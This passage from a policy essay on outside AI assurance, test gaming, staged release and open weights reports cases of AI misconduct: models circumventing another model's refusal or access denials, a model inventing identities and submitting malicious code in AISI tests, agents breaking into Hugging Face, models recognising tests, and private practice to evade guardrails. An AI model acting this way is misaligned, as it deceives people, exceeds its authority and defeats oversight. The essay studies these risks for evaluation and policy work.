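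Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to the code's terms: level 1 to "best practice", level 2 to "the state of the art" and level 3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, not the EU's, and they note that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance. The code covers public disclosure in much less detail. Signatories send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce a risk.

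California's frontier AI law requires large developers to state in their transparency reports to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require them to use any, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt more with who may test AI models than with what developers must publish. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify models, and that certification give developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and that the public have a way to report misconduct. Bills can change a great deal before they pass, and some never pass, so anyone writing a policy should check the current text and status of both, and of Illinois's SB 315.

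The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The accord requires less than employee-like access, so a developer can meet it while giving assessors only part of what they asked for.

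### Terms that bear on gaming

Since these rules leave so much open, most protection against gaming has to come from the contract. Its most important term specifies who can read the test items. If the developer's staff have to see some items for safety or legal reasons, the contract should name those people, bar them from model training and require a record of what they saw.

The next most important term is whether the developer may retrain the model on the assessor's findings. The developer should be allowed to, as long as the assessor withholds some findings to test whether the retraining fixed the problems.

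Suppose an assessor finds 60 prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It divides them at random, gives 30 to the developer and keeps 30. After the repair, the model blocks 29 of the 30 prompts the developer saw but only 12 of the 30 the assessor kept. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Some of the 60 attacks may have worked only by luck and would have failed on a second try, but the random split spreads those roughly evenly between the two groups. The developer has mostly blocked particular prompts and left the weakness in place. If the model had blocked 27 of the unseen prompts, the repair would look genuine, at least for attacks of that kind.

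If the developer gets all 60 at once because of a serious danger, the contract should provide time and money for the assessor to write new ones.

| Term | Leaves room for gaming | Leaves less room |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Developer can log or read them | Only the assessor can read them, or named staff who don't train models |
| Findings | Developer gets every example and retrains before the only retest | Assessor keeps a random share, or writes new items, for the retest |
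| Model version | "The latest model" | A fixed version, with a check that it matches the one released |
| Runs | Developer shows the runs it chooses | Full list of runs and set-ups, including those it dropped |
| Depth | Prompting only, with safeguards on | Helpful-only version and fine-tuning, plus training records for behaviour tests |
| Time | A few days before launch | At least 20 business days of working access |
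| Payment | Fee or future work depends on the developer's approval | Fixed fee agreed in advance; funding and past access to the test disclosed |
| Publication | Developer can remove findings without saying so | Report marks redactions and refusals, and explains their effect |
| Staff | Assessor speaks only to people the developer picks | Any employee can approach the assessor in confidence |
| Containment | Tester certifies its own environment | Someone else checks the isolation and monitors the run |

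## Staging a model's release, and whether it reduces gaming

Even a well-protected assurance provider can't change much if the developer has already promised to release the model to everyone on a fixed date. Staged release creates points at which the developer can still delay or cancel wider release. Since GPT-2, developers have used those points mainly to limit misuse, so whether they also make test scores harder to game is a separate question.

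### Four stages and the decision before each

| Stage | Decision before it begins | Evidence needed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | May staff run the model as an agent on real systems? | The developer's own tests, and a check that its test environments are isolated | The developer |
| Assurance providers | Is this version close enough to the final one to be worth testing? | A record of the version, its safeguards and earlier test runs | The developer; a provider can only refuse or report |
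| Vetted users | Will the safeguards and account checks hold with real customers? | Outside test results, including attempts to break the safeguards | The developer; a government, by request or order |
| General access | Is the model safe enough for people nobody has vetted? | Records from the vetted stage, and repeat tests on the final version | The developer or a government, even after release if the model is hosted |

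The stages can overlap. Outside experts may still be attacking a model's safeguards when the first customers arrive.

The internal stage is the one outsiders see least. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, its unreleased model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it also introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, and restricted access for an initial period before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent.

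Developers do sometimes stop a release. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

A government can also intervene after general release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reports that the US government issued an export control directive to suspend two Anthropic models the week after their launch. Anthropic withdrew the models and later restored access. It could do this only because the weights had stayed on hosted servers.

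### The staged releases of 2026

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. ITPro names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among the partners. By early June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic thought the model could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and didn't yet have safeguards it considered strong enough for a public release.

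On 9 June, about two months after the preview began, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to the existing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to everyone, with new classifiers that route requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had tested these classifiers itself and invited outsiders to attack them. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many different requests, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway, reasoning that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely and that the aim should be to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

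In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, an Anthropic product head told Nolan (2026) that the company went ahead with the release because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier, so commercial pressure may have played a part.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a much shorter preview, which the government requested. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to restrict the model while the administration built a system for testing new ones. OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It made the model generally available on 9 July.

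Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list of companies. Axios' source and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* both describe the companies as government-approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government who was taking part.

OpenAI wanted to use the 13 days to find out whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they also blocked legitimate work. Outside experts would keep attacking the model. OpenAI planned to reproduce and fix each new jailbreak, then add it to its own tests to catch the same failure if it returned.

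Most of the delay to Astra came before any customer saw it. Nearly four weeks passed between the first warning and the release on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that in that time the company strengthened the model's training against harmful requests and prepared a monitor that can stop an agent acting without permission. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 series.

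The vetted stage for Astra was short. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of testers.

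In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, to select customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attack testing. The Indian Express reports that all approved Red customers should get access over the coming weeks, but mentions no further test that the model has to pass first. Since the plan stops at approved customers, it is closer to lasting restricted access than to a step towards general release.

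The developers justified all these stages mainly by the risk of misuse. OpenAI also worried that Astra itself might take unauthorised actions, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar reason. The developers didn't mention protecting safety tests as a reason for staging when they announced Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra.

### When staging can reduce gaming

Staging can still help because it can give a developer time between finishing a model and having to decide on its release. Testers can use that time to ask questions that the model could not have been trained on. A period of testing by assurance providers is enough for this, without a preview for 20 or 200 companies.

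The benefit depends on five conditions:

- The developer freezes the model and its safeguards before the test begins.
- The testers write the test after the freeze, or open one that they had sealed.
- The test items don't return to the developer.
- The developer releases the same model that the testers tested.
- Enough time remains to act on the result.

OpenAI partly met the first two with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of real ability if Astra's training data ends before the disclosures. But OpenAI ran the test itself, so nobody outside the company could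 confirm the order of events.

The third condition is getting harder to meet. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. It promises not to train new Claude models on this data and to log all human access to it, but it will use the data to defend against new jailbreaks. That defense should detect an assurance provider's secret jailbreaks, and Anthropic could then improve its classifiers against them without breaking its promises. To prevent this, the provider would need an exemption or a secure enclave.

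The Mythos releases didn't meet the fourth condition. Anthropic must have learned a good deal from two months with Mythos Preview about what such models can do and how people use them. But Fable 5 is a newer model with different safeguards, so a test score for Mythos Preview doesn't measure Fable 5. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that an evaluation of an open-weight model provides little information about copies that others have modified. The same caution applies when the developer modifies the model.

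There was little time for testing in both of OpenAI's main releases. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted about nine business days, less than half the time the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, although some outside testing may have started earlier. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but didn't regard them as substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

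Apollo's other reason was that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Staging doesn't solve this problem.

### How staging can fail, and what real use can add

Staging does little to reduce gaming if the developer retrains the model between stages on what the testers found. OpenAI planned something close to this for the GPT-5.6 preview, which was reasonable because customers are better off if it fixes each jailbreak quickly. But once OpenAI adds those jailbreaks to its own tests, a high score on them shows only that the fixes still work.

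OpenAI partly dealt with this in its tests of Astra by retesting the old jailbreaks and running new attacks. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. Reporting results for the old and new attacks separately would let readers see how well the repairs carry over to new attacks.

Another problem is that partners with early access often run their own tests, and some will post the prompts along with the results. This can't change a frozen model's weights, but a model with web access may find the answers, and the developer's next model may be trained on them. With 200 partners, at least one will probably publish test material unless the terms of the preview forbid it until testing ends.

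Releasing a model to vetted users first can also expose gaming before the general release, because it shows how the model behaves in real use. Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way, by measuring its cars' emissions on the road.

OpenAI's figures show how this could work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks using records of its staff's earlier work. Its monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. If the simulation is accurate, 100,000 similar tasks in real use should produce about 63 flags, or roughly 36 to 89 after allowing for chance in both counts. If the same monitor flagged 150, that would mean the simulation had made the model look better than it was.

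The comparison would be worth making because Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. OpenAI cautions that staff use differs from customers' use, so a higher count among customers might only mean that customers set different tasks. The comparison should begin with internal use, where the tasks are most alike.

### One four-week preview, run two ways

Suppose a developer plans a four-week preview of a hosted model. It has agreed to make the model generally available only if an assurance provider can show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of a certain kind of harmful request get past the safeguards. The provider has drawn two sealed sets of 600 prompts at random from the same pool. We consider two versions of the preview, and the model starts out equally weak in both.

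| Week | Preview that meets the conditions | Preview that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer freezes the model; provider opens the first set, and 48 of 600 prompts succeed (8%) | The same |
| 2 | Developer gets the failure rate and a short description of the weakness | Developer gets all 48 prompts, and a partner posts similar ones online |
| 3 | Developer repairs the model using its own prompts, then freezes the new version | Developer trains the model on the 48 prompts and the posted ones |
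| 4 | Provider opens the second set, and 18 of 600 succeed (3%) | Provider reruns the first set, and 6 of 600 succeed (1%) |

The second preview scored better, but its score is weaker evidence of safety. The 1% shows that the developer has fixed at least 42 of the 48 known failures. The developer may have fixed the underlying weakness, or the model may only have learned to recognise those prompts and close copies of them. In that case, new prompts might still succeed 7% of the time. A margin of error around the 1% wouldn't account for this, because it is valid only if the prompts are new to the model.

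In the first preview, the 95% interval for the final score runs from about 1.9% to 4.7%, so the model meets the agreed standard. The developer retrained the model halfway through, which was acceptable because it then froze the model again and the new test used prompts the developer had never seen. A second attempt makes a lucky pass slightly more likely. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass about one test in 40 by chance, or about one preview in 20 if allowed two attempts.

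The 3% result still applies only to that version of the model, to attacks like those in the pool, and to the amount of effort the provider put in. If the developer changes the safeguards the day after release, it needs another test. The result also wouldn't support a claim about dangerous capability.

If the final score had been 6%, the developer would have had to extend the preview or cancel the release. Both are difficult once a company has announced a date for general access, so companies should announce the test and the pass mark before the date.

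### Evidence that late tests help

OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.6 and Astra and Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 do not compare gaming with and without staging. Comparing staged releases with unstaged ones would be weak evidence anyway, because developers stage the models they consider most dangerous and also test those models hardest. Any difference in the scores could therefore have several causes.

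The weaker evidence concerns tests written after a model was trained, whatever the release plan. OpenAI built two tests of Astra's behaviour after it finished training the model. In one, another model refuses to approve a risky command, and the tested model can accept the refusal or try to get around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the tested model gets a warning or is denied access while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past this in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

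Astra can't have trained on either test. OpenAI had trained it to respect restrictions in general, so the results suggest that this training carried over to new situations. The 19% also suggests that late tests can produce unflattering results. But OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and chose which to report.

AISI's work on Astra is more informative, because AISI is an outside body and its test found something that a similar OpenAI test had missed. OpenAI had given Astra very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. Astra never attacked that target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting.

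AISI wrote a new test based on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software. The test also used hard hacking tasks, but made it look as though someone had left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took part in simulated attacks on outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, and made useful contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, Astra took part in such attacks in 2 of 500 runs.

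Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result of zero would have viewed the model too favourably. But the two tests differ in other ways besides who wrote them, and Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that AISI's environment was simulated. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

These results are a good reason to have outsiders run new tests on a finished model. They don't show that staging was necessary, since a developer could get the same benefit by waiting a few weeks and releasing the model to everyone at once. The case for the waiting period rests mostly on the statistics of repeated feedback and on Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which training on prompts close to the test improved the test score but little else.

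### Objections to staging

Delaying a release hurts users, especially cyber defenders. OpenAI complained that the government's process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Cautious safeguards can have a similar effect after release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

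Developers can reduce this drawback by giving defenders access first, as both companies have done. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends it for work such as finding flaws and checking patches.

A period of restricted access also gives software makers time to fix the flaws that models find. The Indian Express reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that the model helped develop working attacks on 588 unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. If such a model had been released to everyone on the first day, attackers could have used it to exploit flaws before maintainers fixed them. This argument weakens as rival models catch up, because attackers will then have similar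 tools whatever the developer decides.

Companies with early access also gain an advantage over their competitors. Stripe, a payments company with early access to Fable 5, told Anthropic that the model had done in a day a job that would have taken a team over two months. Early partners may hesitate to publish bad results if they hope to be invited to the next preview. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for bodies such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. This widens the group with access, but OpenAI still decides who joins.

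It would be better for the developer to publish its criteria, provide a way to apply, and have someone else hear complaints. Toh and Jain go further, proposing that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which class of model. Their system would permanently restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations, so it would replace staged release rather than improve it.

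The GPT-5.6 preview also gave the government influence without clear rules. Axios describes it as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A company can in theory refuse such a request but may not feel able to, and an excluded customer has no decision to appeal. The best defence of the request is that officials may know of threats they can't disclose, and that a short delay does less damage than suspending a model people already rely on, as happened with Fable 5. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

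Government involvement does not reduce gaming if officials only approve a list of customers. It could help if a body such as CAISI ran its own sealed tests on the frozen model and had the power to delay the release.

The most serious objection is that a model can do harm before the first stage of outside release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Fortune (2026) reports that a model OpenAI had never released played a key role, and that the company didn't learn of the attack for a week. OpenAI believes the safeguards it had already built for customers would have prevented the attack, but they weren't in force during the test. Restricting customers' access would therefore have made no difference.

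Staging therefore has to start inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training, and the alignment tests that Astra faced before internal use are a step in that direction. But OpenAI sets those tests and judges the results. It could also keep retraining a failed model until the model passes the same tests, and only an embedded assessor with access to the training records could notice.

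## What open release does for safety tools built by the community

Outsiders can study a hosted model only on the developer's terms. If the developer releases the weights, researchers who will never get a contract with a large company can examine the model's internals, retrain it and build tools with it. This is why many people who make safety tools argue for open release. But "open release" can mean several things, and the best-known tools need only some of them.

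### Weights, evaluations and testing software

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets (including evaluation data), code (including evaluation code) and weights. A developer can open any of these parts while keeping the rest closed. For a tool-maker, the useful division is between a model's weights, the evaluations (questions, answers and results) and the software that runs those evaluations on a model.

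| What the developer opens | What a tool-maker gains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's internal activity, the freedom to retrain it, and a copy that never changes | The training records that would explain why the model behaves as it does |
| Evaluations | Examples to train a tool on, and a target to measure it against | A fair test of any tool trained on those examples |
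| Testing software | A common procedure, so that different groups' results are comparable | The model and the questions |

With the weights, a researcher can watch a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. They can also train the model on a correct demonstration, as Taylor and colleagues did to expose sandbagging. Anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment exactly, whereas outsiders can't rerun an old experiment on a hosted model once the company has changed or retired it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts it as a benefit of open models that providers can't change or withdraw a copy already in use, and notes that some of AISI's own work on model transparency requires weights.

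Sometimes a tool-maker needs less than the weights. Most guardrails work out a probability that a prompt is harmful, and the user picks a cut-off above which to block it. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. At a high cut-off, a guardrail flags 80 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones. Its recall (the share of harmful prompts it catches) and its precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) are both 80%. At a lower cut-off it flags 95 harmful prompts and 120 harmless ones, so recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 44%. A standard measure called average precision sums up this tradeoff over every cut-off:

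AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ,

where Rₖ and Pₖ are the recall and precision at the k-th cut-off. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, point out that nobody can calculate this for a service that returns only a label, and give GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure as examples. The provider could solve the problem by returning the probabilities, without releasing any weights.

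Their paper is the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. It is the fullest statement of the case that openness helps safety, but the people behind it have a stake in the answer. Mozilla paid for part of the work, and the contributors include staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face.

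### The main tools and who uses them

Test frameworks are the least controversial kind of safety tool. Inspect, which AISI publishes, runs a model on a set of questions with whatever tools the tester allows, scores the answers and saves a transcript of each run. CAISI uses it to run evaluations and built its tool for finding cheating on top of it. This is good evidence that Inspect is useful, because CAISI belongs to a different government and could have written its own software. Inspect also works with hosted models, so it doesn't depend on anyone releasing weights, and testers can run secret questions through it.

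Petri automates part of probing a model's behaviour. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with results for 14 models. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, for example an employee who discovers fraud. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the replies of any software tools over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and similar faults. Like Inspect, Petri needs only prompt access to the model it examines. A developer could train against the 111 starting descriptions that Anthropic released, but the auditor improvises, and anyone can write new descriptions and keep them private. That makes Petri harder to game than a fixed list of questions, though a model may still notice that the situations are invented.

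Guardrail models are safety tools whose own weights can be released. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, also in October 2025, in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell them. The model reads a written policy along with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it, so a website can change its rules by editing the policy. Many other guardrails learn a fixed idea of harm during training. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, for developers who lack the examples to train one, and for uses where a well-explained label matters more than speed.

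Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% for accuracy on OpenAI's own multi-policy test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger model. Both figures are low partly because OpenAI counts a message as correct only if the model gets every policy right. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would score 0.86⁵, or about 47%. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's comparison because the test is internal, but they can download the guardrail and run their own tests on it.

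Meta's Llama Guard family is older, and its third version was one of the ten guardrails in Young's study. People who have downloaded it can keep running it whatever Meta decides, but they depend on Meta or someone else able to retrain it for protection against new kinds of attack.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is where tool-makers can't do without the weights of the model they examine. François and colleagues expect long-term benefits from Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind made for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. At any point in its work, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that rewrites the list as

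x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern and nearly all the f's are zero. The few patterns that remain often correspond to something a person can name, such as a mention of a city or a hostile tone. Training these networks for every layer takes a lot of computing power, so sharing them saves other researchers the expense. But each one fits only the model it came from. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the Gemma 2 autoencoders are no use for studying it.

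The proceedings also report an 18% improvement on TruthfulQA from representation engineering, a method that reads and adjusts such internal patterns directly. This result needs the same checks as any other from a public test.

These tools overlap a good deal, and many don't work together. François and colleagues found that this raises costs most for people who build on open models, because hosted services usually include some filters. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in February 2025 with $27 million, tries to reduce the waste. ROOST (2025) reports that in its first year it open-sourced existing code, received more code as donations from companies, revived abandoned projects and built new tools. It also worked with OpenAI for months on gpt-oss-safeguard and set up a community for people who use such models. OpenAI later used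 that community to release a set of policies for protecting teenagers, and invited others to translate and extend them.

ROOST argues that closed systems concentrate risk and that open tools improve safety in practice. So far, the evidence mostly shows that people are building things with open tools. ROOST describes a hackathon where people built demonstrations with open safety models, which suggests interest but doesn't show that the tools protect users on live websites.

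### What weight release costs

Nobody can recall released weights or force users to install a fix. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) add that a malicious user has good reason to keep a flawed version, and that products built on the model can inherit its flaws.

Seger and colleagues accept that open code has helped defenders more than attackers in traditional software. They expected the balance to shift for highly capable models because finding a model's weaknesses takes more time and money, fixes are often uncertain, and attackers can use fine-tuning to remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities. François and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They quote two officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who described a general consensus that open security tools do more good than harm, partly because attackers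 will often get them anyway.

That consensus formed around tools that need a skilled operator. A model that supplies the skill itself is a different case, and evidence from 2026 supports some of Seger's concerns. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, their safeguards did little to prevent misuse. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly on tasks that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times, without retraining the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a research group, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's risky tasks.

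Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes the most specific example, an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned public fixes for Firefox security flaws into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Security fixes to open-source software may become public before users receive the update, and anyone who studies a fix can work out what the flaw was. Z.ai can't withdraw the model, but browser makers can ship updates sooner.

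Low prices help both safety researchers and criminals. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. With $1,000, either a researcher or a criminal could pay for 11 runs with Opus 4.5 or about 840 with V4-Pro.

Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. They disagree about how quickly ordinary organisations can use what defenders learn, and the experience of one well-staffed technology company is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals could.

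Opening a guardrail is less dangerous than opening a model that can hack, but it has a cost of its own. An attacker with a copy can practise in private until something gets through. Suppose that each rewording of a harmful request has a 2% chance of slipping past. If a hosted service closes the account after five attempts, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time. With a copy at home and 200 attempts, the chance is

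1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%,

and the successful wording will probably also work on any website running the same guardrail in the same way. A website that uses gpt-oss-safeguard keeps some protection if its policy is secret, because the attacker has to guess what the guardrail was told to look for. A developer could also train a chatbot against an open guardrail, the risk that led MLCommons to hide its grading models.

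Tool-makers can also mislead themselves by training and testing on the same public prompts. The guardrail that dropped from 91% to 34% on Young's new prompts is an example. Some uses have no public test. François and colleagues found few safety benchmarks for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, so a Swahili-language website may have no evidence about a guardrail beyond its good score in English.

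### Alternatives to releasing everything at once

Seger and colleagues thought openness had brought large net benefits so far, and they didn't want every model kept closed. For the riskiest models, they recommended that developers first look for less dangerous ways to get most of those benefits, such as staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and a wider public role in decisions about AI. Developers have since tried several of these.

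A developer can gate a model's weights by giving them only to approved applicants. Solaiman considers this unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers share files within their circles without the developer seeing it. She thinks it still discourages some people, though. A licence that only restricts how people may use a model is easier for a malicious user to ignore.

With research access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but approved researchers can do more than send prompts. This can be enough for testing a dangerous capability, and OpenAI has given this kind of access to Goodfire, the interpretability company. It is less useful to tool-makers in general, because the developer decides who gets access, and other researchers can't repeat or build on the results without the same permission.

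In one form of staged release, the developer first offers a hosted version, watches how people use it, and releases the weights later if nothing goes badly wrong. Stability AI's plan to do this with Stable Diffusion failed when the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Solaiman concluded from this that a developer needs to have its safety measures ready and the weights secure before the first stage. She also estimated that serious research into a system's effects on society takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so 12 days would have been too short even without a leak.

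VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had indefinitely postponed its first open language model in years, which had been due in July 2025. Sam Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and couldn't pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. A delay like this does users little harm, but it helps only if the developer would cancel the release after a bad result.

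Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 combined some of these ideas. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. In the meantime, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so he had a commercial reason for the warning as well as a safety one.

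Two weeks is about ten business days, half of what the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The controls Z.ai strengthened are also the part of the model users can most easily remove. Testing with partners was more useful, if they could fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Seger and colleagues warn that a model that behaves safely under restricted access may not once anyone can retrain it.

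Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, has described a more cautious approach. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes asking whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. The company is also researching whether a model can lack dangerous abilities without losing general intelligence. If that worked, it would be better than a safeguard, because users who removed the model's refusals would gain little dangerous ability.

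The order of the stages matters as much as their length. In July 2026, AISI planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 only after the company had released the weights, too late for its findings to stop the release. It would be better for the developer to give assurance providers the weights under contract while everyone else has hosted access. The providers could retrain the model, examine its internals and run secret tests on their own machines, and their findings could still change the decision to release the weights. No American rule requires this, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly covers only certain closed models so far.

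### How long a restriction lasts

If a company keeps a capable model closed, other developers will eventually release an open model that does about as well. Several groups have measured how long this takes.

| Who measured it, and when | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index of capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro on tests in several fields | About 8 months |
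| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, illustrates a lag of this size. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's general index, between two closed models from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 149.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. However, Kimi K2.6's true score could be anywhere from about 148 to 159, a range that includes GPT-5.5's estimate.

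Gaming may partly explain CAISI's longer lag. Interconnects says the result was hugely affected by CAISI's decision to include PortBench, a private benchmark, and a version of ARC-AGI-2 scored differently from the public leaderboards. If open developers fit their models to public tests more closely than closed developers do, an index of public tests will understate the gap, though a few unusual tests could also overstate it. Interconnects adds that CAISI and Epoch both ran the models in simple set-ups, without the coding software that the models learned to use in training. AISI also thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

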